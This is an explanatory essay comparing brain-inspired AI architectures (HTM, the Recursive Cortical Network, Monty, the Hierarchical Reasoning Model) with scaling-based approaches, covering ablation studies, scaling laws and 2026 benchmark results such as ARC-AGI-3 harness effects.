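LeCun trains the world model to predict an abstract summary of the next state instead of its pixels, so that it can leave out irrelevant details. A robot pushing a cup has to predict where the cup will go, but not how every reflection on it will change.

His group at Meta tested part of this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained a version to predict the effects of actions, using less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. They installed it on arms in two laboratories that had not supplied any of the recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the program predicted the results of different sequences of movements and chose the sequence whose result was closest to the picture. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts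 to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else.

This is better evidence than a diagram because the world model and the planner worked together in a new place. But picking up a cup is a narrow task. The "cost" was only the distance between the predicted state and the picture, and for longer tasks the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps. The experiment therefore didn't test the intrinsic cost or the configurator. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded the company Advanced Machine Intelligence to continue developing world models.

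### The bitter lesson

The history of AI gives reasons to distrust all three designs. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that search and learning, two general methods that use more computation, have repeatedly outperformed AI systems that researchers built their own knowledge into.

In chess, programs based on massive search beat those designed around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods such as hidden Markov models overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later overtook the statistical methods. Sutton argued that hand-built knowledge often helps at first, but that progress then slows because people have to keep adding more.

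In DeepMind's game-playing programs, learning has so far replaced examples of human play and the rules used to look ahead. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and in 2017 it beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Both programs still needed the rules of Go to look ahead. MuZero, introduced in 2019, learned its own model of how each game worked. It matched the earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also learned 57 Atari games.

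Each step removed something that people had supplied, and the programs became stronger or more general. But MuZero still had a separate search procedure, a memory of past games and a reward. The designers had to specify the reward, because nothing in Go itself makes winning better than losing. If they had reversed its sign, MuZero would have learned to lose.

Learning may replace more of these parts. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind reported a system that discovered a rule for reinforcement learning by training many agents in many environments. Agents using this rule did better on Atari games than agents using rules designed by people, but the environments still supplied the rewards.

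Marblestone draws a similar distinction in his Asterisk reply to the bitter lesson. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, where he expects neuroscience to be most useful. He also describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari program as partly inspired by the brain, because it replayed stored experiences, as the hippocampus seems to, and learned from errors in predicting reward. Its designers had to give it a place to store those experiences but didn't have to decide what it should learn from them.

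Sutton accepts dividing an agent into components but opposes filling them with human knowledge. *The Alberta Plan* (2022), which he wrote with colleagues, describes an agent with four components: perception, a policy for choosing actions, value estimates and a model of the world. This design looks a lot like LeCun's.

The bitter lesson therefore applies most to versions of Soar that depend on people to write the rules, although Soar can also add its own rules through chunking. It also applies to Hyperon, because its designers chose several reasoning methods and have to make them work together. It applies less to LeCun's design, since most of its modules learn, but the division into six modules is still a human guess. A single large network might learn to plan and evaluate without a separate module for each, much as MuZero learned the rules that AlphaZero had been given.

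Reward is harder to absorb in this way. A system can learn to predict what people will approve of, but only after someone has chosen their approval as the target. Byrnes lists a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants as one thing engineers might put in an artificial steering subsystem, but says nobody knows how to implement it.

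## What have systems modelled on the neocortex achieved?

Researchers have built several systems on theories of the neocortex, and each has done one kind of task well: spotting odd readings in a stream of data, reading distorted text, recognising household objects or solving puzzles on a grid. Some needed far less training than competing systems, but none has come close to the breadth that AGI requires. It is hard to tell how much of their success comes from cortical features, because a system can work well for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

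### Hierarchical Temporal Memory

Hawkins co-founded Numenta in 2005 to turn his memory-prediction framework into software. The result was Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), a program that learns sequences and predicts what comes next. Despite its name, the version that Numenta used to detect anomalies had only one level.

A typical network has 2,048 columns of 32 cells each. Each input activates about 40 columns, and that set of columns identifies the input. Which cells fire inside those columns depends on what came before. For example, after learning the sequences ABCD and XBCY, the network uses the same columns for C in both but different cells, so it can predict D after ABC and Y after XBC. Each prediction prepares particular cells to fire. If an input activates a column with no prepared cells, all 32 fire at once, which marks the input as unexpected.

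Numenta used these surprises to detect anomalies. The score for each input is

anomaly score = 1 − (active columns the network predicted ÷ all active columns)

If the network predicted 30 of the 40 columns, the score is 0.25. Noisy data constantly produces small prediction errors, so a second step compares the recent average score with its usual range and raises an alarm only when the average is unusually high.

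In 2017 Subutai Ahmad and colleagues at Numenta tested HTM on the company's own benchmark, which has 58 streams of data such as server traffic, machine temperatures and demand for taxis in New York. HTM scored 70.1 out of 100, compared with 69.9 for a rival open-source program and 47.1 for Twitter's detector. It learned continuously and needed no labelled examples, which is useful in a factory or a data centre. But without its second, statistical step it scored only 53.6, so much of its lead came from ordinary statistics. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later criticised the benchmark because its labels missed several days of taxi demand that were as unusual as the ones it marked.

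HTM did not become a general learner. Numenta later used one feature of HTM, the small share of units active at any moment, to make ordinary neural networks run more efficiently. Meanwhile, Hawkins developed a new theory of what a column does.

### The Recursive Cortical Network

Dileep George, who wrote the 2008 patent application with Hawkins, left Numenta and co-founded Vicarious. In 2017 he and his colleagues described their Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) in *Science*. They tested it on text CAPTCHAs, the distorted, overlapping letters that websites used to tell people from programs. These are hard for a computer to read because separating the letters depends largely on recognising them, and vice versa.

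RCN represents a letter's outline separately from its colour and texture, so it can learn a letter in plain black and recognise it in stripes. It builds each outline from short pieces of contour that can shift a little. Sideways connections make neighbouring pieces shift together, so the outline can bend without breaking.

To read a CAPTCHA, RCN first makes an upward pass that proposes letters. A downward pass then checks how well each proposal accounts for the edges in the image. Finally, RCN picks the set of letters that best explains the whole image. If one letter covers part of another, RCN doesn't count the hidden part against the letter behind.

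RCN solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's and about 57% of those from Yahoo and PayPal. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1% of them. RCN had learned from a few clean examples of each character. A conventional neural network trained on millions of images solved 89.9% of the reCAPTCHAs. Widening the gaps between letters by 15% cut that network's accuracy to 38.4% but did not reduce RCN's.

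This is good evidence that the right built-in structure can reduce the data a system needs and help it cope with small changes. But people chose that structure to recognize shapes, and RCN could not learn what the words meant. Vicarious turned to industrial robots, and a robotics company owned by Alphabet bought it in 2022.

### The Thousand Brains theory

In the memory-prediction framework, low levels of the cortex handle fragments and only higher levels represent whole objects. In the Thousand Brains theory, which Hawkins and his colleagues set out in 2019, every cortical column instead learns models of complete objects.

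A column receives signals from only a small patch of skin or retina, so it has to learn through movement. If a person touches a cup in the dark with one fingertip, the smooth curve they feel could belong to a cup, a bottle or a bowl. If the finger then moves up a few centimetres to a rim and sideways to a handle, the arrangement of these parts identifies the cup.

To use the arrangement, the column must track where the finger is on the cup, not where it is in the room. In the theory, each column does this with a **reference frame**, a coordinate system attached to the object. Hawkins thinks columns contain neurons similar to grid cells, which track an animal's position in its surroundings. Neuroscientists found grid cells near the hippocampus, but direct evidence for them in ordinary cortical columns is limited.

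A person who grasps the cup with a whole hand usually recognises it without moving. The theory attributes this to **voting**, in which each column has its own list of possible objects and the columns exchange these lists until they agree. The brain therefore contains thousands of models of a cup, which gives the theory its name.

Clay and colleagues explain that Hawkins expects columns to use reference frames for concepts in mathematics and society as well as for physical objects such as cups. Extending the theory to abstract concepts would make it an account of general intelligence, but this extension is much more speculative than the account of touch.

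### How Monty recognises a mug

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first program built on the theory. It models each cortical column as a **learning module**, without simulating individual neurons. The module stores each object as a set of points in three dimensions and records the surface's orientation, curvature and colour at each point.

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes how Monty learns and recognises objects in a simulator. During training, the researchers give Monty each object's name and orientation while a sensor scans the object's surface. Monty can later recognise a mug through the following steps.

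1. **Sensing.** A sensor module views a patch of the mug through a window of 64 by 64 pixels, which includes information about depth. It sends the learning module a short message with the location of the point at the centre, the direction and curvature of the surface there, and the colour.
2. **Forming hypotheses.** The learning module lists possible combinations of object, orientation and position on the object. It calculates the orientations from the surface. In a flat example, if a stored point faces 30° and the sensor finds a surface facing 90°, the object must have turned by 60°. Monty can therefore recognise objects in orientations it has never encountered.
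3. **Moving.** The sensor moves, say 5 centimetres up. The module works out where this would put the sensor under each hypothesis. It might now be at the rim of a mug but still on the side of a taller soup can.
4. **Updating the evidence.** The module compares what the sensor finds with what it has stored for each of those places. A surface facing the wrong way lowers a hypothesis's score. A wrong colour can't lower it, because the designers wanted Monty to rely mainly on shape, as people do.
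5. **Voting.** If there are several modules, they share their best hypotheses and adjust them for the distance between their sensors. A module whose sensor is on the handle can therefore tell another which part of the mug it should be sensing, as well as that the object is probably a mug.
6. **Choosing the next movement.** The module lines up its two leading candidates and looks for the place where they differ most.

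The last step uses a simple rule. If *x* is a point on the leading candidate and *y* a point on its rival, the module picks the *x* with the largest value of

minimum over all *y* of the distance from *x* to *y*

Suppose the mug's body is as wide as the soup can. When the two shapes are overlaid, most points on the mug's side nearly coincide with points on the can, but the outer edge of the handle might be 3 centimetres from the can's nearest point, so Monty moves its sensor there. If it finds a handle, the mug's score rises and the can's falls. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads the others by a set margin. If that doesn't happen within a fixed number of steps, such as 500, it gives its best guess.

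### How well Monty did

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on the YCB set of 77 household objects, which includes cups, cutlery and food boxes. Monty had seen each object in 14 orientations. The researchers then made the task harder by adding errors to the sensor readings, using new orientations and giving every object the same bright blue colour.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in orientation |
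|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor errors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Sensor errors and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Sensor errors, new orientations and all objects blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time, so even 73.1% is impressive for a program that had never encountered these changes. The orientation errors make Monty look slightly better than it is, because the researchers calculated them only when Monty had named the right object. They also allowed for symmetry. A plain bowl looks the same from many sides, so if Monty couldn't distinguish several orientations, they used the one closest to the truth. That seems fair, since the stored models overlapped closely when the researchers turned them to those orientations.

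Moving the sensor more intelligently helped, and most of the benefit came from having it follow the surface and its curves. The system then reached a confident answer more often and in fewer steps than when the sensor moved at random from a fixed viewpoint. Adding deliberate tests of the leading hypotheses raised accuracy only from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

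Monty needed far fewer steps when more learning modules voted together, while its accuracy stayed about the same. Some of this gain may come from having more modules rather than from voting, because the researchers stopped each run as soon as two modules had reached an answer, however many there were. The second-fastest of sixteen modules will usually finish sooner than the slower of two, even without voting. The paper doesn't report a test with the same modules and voting switched off.

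If the sufficiency claim is right, more copies of the cortical unit should produce more intelligence. In these experiments, more copies in Monty produced the same answers sooner. But the task was to recognise single objects, which gave the extra modules almost no chance to show a new ability. Clay and colleagues expect larger arrangements of modules to represent objects made of other objects, and eventually abstract ideas, but the experiments didn't include such arrangements.

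### Monty against deep learning

The researchers compared Monty with vision transformers, neural networks that apply the transformer design to images. They kept Monty's sensor in one place for these tests so that it couldn't look behind the objects.

After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% correctly, and a transformer trained from scratch identified about 30%. After eight views, Monty reached 88%, although its average error in orientation was still 46°. Only a transformer pretrained on 14 million other images learned to name the objects as quickly, and it was worse at judging their orientation.

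Monty also did much better than the transformer when they learned the objects one at a time. Monty learned all 77 with only a small loss of accuracy, whereas the transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training on a new object changes connections that the network was using for the old ones.

Monty avoids forgetting old objects when it learns new ones by giving each object its own reference frame and leaving the others unchanged. This is sensible, but it makes the comparison with the transformer less surprising, since adding a separate record doesn't erase existing ones. The researchers reply that Monty's memory is small, with about 4 million stored numbers against the transformer's 86 million. But Monty checks each new observation against every object it knows, so ten times as many objects would require roughly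 ten times as much computing for each recognition. The researchers hope to reduce this by merging models that share parts.

The most striking figure in the paper is that Monty used 528 million times less computing for training than the pre-trained transformer. Almost all of that gap comes from the earlier training. The transformer went through 14 million images 90 times, or 1.26 billion image presentations. Learning the YCB objects took 25 passes through 1,078 images, or about 27,000 presentations. Counting only this second stage, Monty's advantage would be about 11,000 times. Its advantage over the transformer trained from scratch was about 34,000 times. (The paper prints "34,0000", but its other numbers imply 34,000.)

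These smaller ratios are still huge, and they suggest that a system with built-in knowledge of three-dimensional space can learn shapes with very little training. But the extra 1.26 billion presentations trained the transformer to sort images into more than 21,000 categories, so it had learned about many things Monty had never encountered.

Clay and colleagues want the system to do anything the neocortex can do, including language, abstract concepts and understanding other minds. So far the tests cover several of their other goals, all to do with perceiving single objects: recognising an object and its orientation, coping with sensor errors, learning from a few examples, and learning new objects without forgetting old ones. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test learning without labels, moving objects, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world. They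 also didn't test language, long-term planning or abstract thought. The movements were easier than real ones because the simulator let the sensor jump to its target.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) takes much less from the neocortex than Monty does, but has attracted far more attention. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2025) based it on three features of the brain: cortical areas form a hierarchy, activity changes more slowly in higher areas than in lower ones, and signals loop back, letting the brain improve its first interpretation.

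HRM has two modules of equal size, which the researchers describe as a slow high-level planner and a fast low-level worker. The low-level module updates its state several times, then the high-level module updates once, using the result. This pattern repeats a few times before HRM produces an answer. An outer loop then feeds the internal states back in so the model can improve its answer, up to 16 times in all.

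ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system can work out unfamiliar rules. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model of the time. HRM had 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and had trained on about 1,000 puzzles.

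The paper's abstract describes the model's results on difficult sudokus as nearly perfect and mentions 1,000 training examples, but the near-perfect scores in the paper's analysis come from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles. The version trained on 1,000 scored 55%, according to *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025).

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM's activity with recordings from mouse cortex. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent ways a group of units varies. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation in each direction, the ratio is

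(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four equal amounts of variation give a ratio of 4. If one amount makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the ratio is only 1.06. After training, HRM's high-level module had a ratio of 90, about three times the low-level module's 30. In mice, the ratio in higher cortical areas is 2.25 times that in lower ones. HRM's two modules had almost equal ratios before training, so the difference came from learning. This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and doesn't show that the difference helps HRM solve puzzles.

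### What produced HRM's score?

An ablation can answer that question better. Researchers remove or replace one part of a system, keep everything else the same and measure what changes. The original HRM paper had no table of ablations, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, did its own. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) first reports a test on puzzles that HRM's developers could not have seen. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation considered the 32% impressive for such a small model and found no sign of severe overfitting.

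The ablations then gave these results on the public puzzles:

| Change to HRM | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with one ordinary transformer of the same size | Scores within about 5 points of HRM |
| Let the model refine its answer once instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| Raise the number of outer loops from one to eight | Score doubles |
| Train only on the puzzles used for evaluation | Falls from 41% to 31% |

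Most of the score therefore came from repeatedly refining the answer rather than from the hierarchy. The 5-point gap may overstate what the hierarchy added, because HRM used more computation than the transformer. Refinement mattered mainly during training. A model trained with 16 loops scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single loop, even when both had only one attempt at the test.

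The last row of the table is a rough measure of transfer. Training on 560 other puzzles raised the score by only ten points. For the rest of its score, HRM relied on the example pairs from the puzzles it would later have to solve. The rules allowed this because the answers stayed hidden, but people don't approach new puzzles this way.

When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives the new grid and a label for the puzzle, but not the example pairs, so it must have learned in training which rule goes with that label. As ARC Prize points out, HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on. Solving a new puzzle therefore requires retraining, so HRM is still a narrow system even though it succeeded on a test of general reasoning.

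### Removing the hierarchy

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, designed a simpler model than HRM and dropped the biological argument. Her Tiny Recursive Model has one network with two layers and at most 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 87% on the difficult sudokus, beating HRM on all three. ARC Prize gave her paper first place in its 2025 awards.

She explains HRM's two states without any reference to the cortex. One holds the current answer and the other working notes. The model updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats. Using separate networks to update the notes and revise the answer, as HRM does, lowered her model's sudoku score from 87.4% to 82.4%.

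A change in training made a much bigger difference. HRM calculates how to adjust its connections from only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues defended this shortcut partly because they thought a brain could plausibly do something similar. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model reached 56.5% with this more brain-like method and 87.4% when it learned from a full round of updates.

The smaller model shares HRM's main limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model's score fell to zero when the researchers replaced the puzzle's label with a blank or random one.

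In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested the "planner" and "worker" descriptions by interfering with each module while HRM worked. On sudokus, the high-level state held a draft of the solution, as Jolicoeur-Martineau had suggested. On mazes, the low-level state held most of the route until the end. Replacing it with the low-level state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while the same swap in the high-level state had little effect until the final step. The modules' roles therefore depend on the task rather than following a fixed division between planning and detail. Rodrigues and Kang also found that a repeating transformer with a single state did slightly better than HRM on complete sudokus.

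HRM's use of refinement was also inspired by the brain, since feedback loops were one of its three design principles, and the smaller model still updates its notes more often than its answer. But engineers didn't need the neocortex to think of refinement. They had already built transformers that repeatedly refine their own output, such as the Universal Transformer of 2018. According to Fortune (2025), HRM's founders believe their design can surpass transformers entirely, although both of its modules are transformers.

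### What would support the cortical theory?

Calling a successful system brain-like describes where its designers got their ideas. The system's success supports a theory of the neocortex only if performance drops when an ordinary part, using the same data and computing, replaces the brain-like one. HRM's hierarchy did poorly on this test.

Monty hasn't yet had a comparable test. The experiments mainly compared it with a vision transformer, which differs from it in almost every way, so the results can't show which difference matters. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that Monty resembles particle filters, a standard method robots use to find their position on a map by keeping many guesses and dropping those that don't fit. In 2014 Björn Browatzki and colleagues used this method to help a robot recognise objects in its hand.

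A fairer test would give a modern particle filter the same depth readings and the same 77 objects. If it did as well as Monty, the results would support storing objects as three-dimensional maps, but they wouldn't show that cortical columns do so.

The theory's boldest prediction is that the same learning module can handle subjects unrelated to physical space. The team could test this by giving Monty's module, without redesigning it, a simple grammar or a set of family relationships to learn, and comparing its learning speed with that of an ordinary network of the same size.

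## Can one narrow learner become general through scale?

The broadest AI systems so far draw little on theories of the neocortex. Engineers built them by applying existing methods on a larger scale. DeepMind's game-playing programs show that a method can apply widely even though each system it produces is narrow. Language models went further because a single trained network can write, program and prove theorems.

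### One method, many separate players

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games but still relied on some peculiarities of Go, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* lists. Rotating or mirroring a Go board doesn't change what the position means, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each position. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forwards, so AlphaZero dropped it. AlphaZero also predicted the expected result of a game instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in draws.

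During training, AlphaZero adjusts its network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of a game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the result the network predicted, so the first term is large when the prediction was bad. For each legal move, *p* is the probability the network gave it before the program looked ahead, and π is the probability it had afterward. The second term therefore trains the network to predict immediately what the program would find by looking ahead. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large, and *c* sets the strength of this effect.

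Nothing in this formula is specific to chess. DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, except that it scaled the random exploration to the number of legal moves. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, then won 28 of 100 games against it and lost none. But the researchers trained a separate network for each game, each starting from random connections.

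DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game too.

| Program | What people supplied | What one trained network could play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | human games and the rules of Go | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | the rules and symmetries of Go | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | the rules of each game | Go, chess or shogi, but only one of them |
| MuZero (2019) | rewards, and the legal moves in the current position | one board game or one Atari game |

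Even a small change within a game could make a network of this kind fail. Sublime (2024) points out in *The AI Race* that the first version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, could not adapt to maps it hadn't trained on, whereas even weak human players can cope with a new map. That version also played only one of the game's three races. A later version played all three at a very high level, but DeepMind trained a separate agent for each.

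### Gato and the question of transfer

In 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on hundreds of tasks. It could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The researchers converted words, patches of images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence and trained Gato to predict what came next. For most of the games and robot tasks, Gato learned from recordings of specialist programs that had already learned the task. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

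So one set of connections can hold many skills, but Gato might have stored them separately. To test for transfer, the team left four tasks out of the training data and later gave Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared it with networks that had trained on less data beforehand, or on none.

- In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and assembling parts, the network that had trained on everything learned best.
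- In a task that involved collecting apples in a three-dimensional world, earlier training in similar worlds was already enough to get close to the maximum score. Data from other environments added nothing noticeable.
- In the Atari game *Boxing*, a network that started from scratch did better than any that had trained beforehand. The researchers suspected that the game looked too different from everything else.

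Transfer therefore occurred, but unevenly. Gato had only 1.2 billion parameters, partly because it had to control a robot in real time, so the experiment couldn't show whether a larger network would transfer more.

In 2023, DeepMind got a more encouraging result with RT-2, a model trained on text and images from the web and then trained to output robot movements as well. It succeeded in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects, settings or instructions, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. Knowledge from the web probably helped, since RT-2 could follow instructions that depended on ideas missing from the robot data. But RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, which may explain some of the improvement.

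### How predicting text can teach other subjects

A language model's basic training task is as narrow as AlphaZero's. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives the actual next token a probability of *P*, its loss is −ln *P*. A probability of ¼ gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of ½ gives 0.69. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over trillions of tokens.

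Predicting text produces broad ability because text is about almost everything. Take the sentence "A ball dropped from 20 metres hits the ground after about ___ seconds." A model that has learned only which words tend to follow each other can predict that a number comes next. To predict "two", and to be right for other heights, it needs something equivalent to the rule that relates height to time. It could memorise one such sentence, but it lacks the capacity to memorise every calculation that people might write down. A rule takes up less space and also works for sentences that weren't in the training data. Similarly, predicting the next line of an argument is easier for a model that keeps track of what each person believes.

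This explains why a model of the subject matter would help a network in training, but it doesn't show that a network will learn one. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a network on sequences of legal moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A second, smaller network could then determine from the first one's internal activity which squares were empty and which player held the others. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the first network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves.

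In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always predicted turns that a driver could really take, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it contained streets that couldn't exist. The networks also performed badly when the researchers forced them to take detours. Good prediction can therefore come from an accurate model of the subject or from an incoherent one that happens to work in familiar cases, and it takes unusual tests to tell which.

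Prediction also gives language models a limited ability to learn new tasks after training. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no change to its connections. Text on the web contains many lists in which each item follows the same pattern, so a model that works out the pattern predicts the next item better. Chess and shogi networks lacked this ability because their training never rewarded them for working out what the task was.

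### What scaling laws measure

Researchers can predict quite accurately how much the loss will fall as models grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted their losses to a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the average loss per token on new text of the same kind as the training text.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
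- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They estimated it at 1.69.
- A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having a network of limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from having limited data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens takes roughly a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and could never exceed 18.5%. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and put E at about 1.82 instead of 1.69, so the shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the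 exact numbers.

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 might represent a large gain in ability or hardly any, because the loss is an average over tokens and an important new skill could barely change it. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on multiplying large numbers. If a model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 90%, its loss on them falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.000045.

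Narrow learners can follow the same kind of curve. Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found in 2022 that AlphaZero-style programs got stronger at Connect Four and Pentago along a power law as their networks grew, though each program learned only one game. Scaling laws for text likewise predict performance on more of the same kind of text, but not on problems unlike anything in that text.

The gap can be large, as it was on ARC-AGI-1, the grid puzzles on which HRM did well. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, reported in December 2024 that GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Over those four years, models became much larger and their losses fell as expected, but they barely improved at working out unfamiliar rules.

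### From predicting text to solving problems

Scores on the ARC puzzles rose when developers changed the training as well as the scale. In the same report, Chollet wrote that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing. The model had trained on some of the public puzzles, though not on those in the test.

Models like o3 first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. A program checks the answers to mathematical or coding problems, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model can also spend longer on a hard question by writing more reasoning before it answers.

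Reinforcement learning trains the same network with a reward. Text prediction teaches the network what people tend to write next, including their mistakes, while the reward favors correct answers over common ones. Reinforcement learning still depends heavily on the prediction training, since a network that started from random connections would almost never solve a hard problem by chance and would have almost no rewards to learn from.

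### General-purpose models in late 2026

*Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (The NESS, March 2024) described language models as narrow AI. It reported that Goertzel expected AGI within three to eight years but didn't think these models were themselves on a path to it. Calling them narrow is hard to defend now, because companies use the same model to write software, prepare financial spreadsheets, draft legal documents and operate other programs, and it can carry information from one job to another.

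The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a common summary of ability, combines results from several tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November 2026 with 65 points. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as the company's flagship from two months earlier, at roughly a sixth of the cost per task.

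OpenAI also reports progress on longer tasks. By its own measurements, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

Other tests rank the models differently. Arena asks users to compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth on Arena at the end of November. The gap is only 25 points, which on the usual formula for such ratings means users would prefer Gemini about 54% of the time. No single score shows which of these models is the most general, and a model can lead an index while lacking an ability the index doesn't test.

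Models have improved on unfamiliar puzzles faster than the earlier record suggested. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed 37.6% as the best verified score by a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the grid puzzles. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%.

### One model with two scores

The newest version of the test, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces puzzles with small games. Players receive no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan their moves. The games involve no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%.

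To play such a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the current state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the history it can see. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so badly, and found two problems with the standard harness (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to keep working out the game again. Second, when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness discarded the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of discarding old parts of the record, used compaction, which summarises a long history. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.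 OpenAI estimated that an average human tester would score 48%.

This raised the question of what counts as a fair test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rejected harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark, but accepted general settings that any customer can use for any task. That distinction seems right, because the settings in OpenAI's experiment gave the model no information about the games and only let it keep what it had worked out for itself.

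ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on games that were not public, with different amounts of reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
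| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, extra reasoning generally helped, although the low setting did worse than none. With OpenAI's context management, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The score in the first row still rose by more than 60 points, even though a model that does no private reasoning should have little of it to keep, so the way the software handled the history probably mattered a great deal too.

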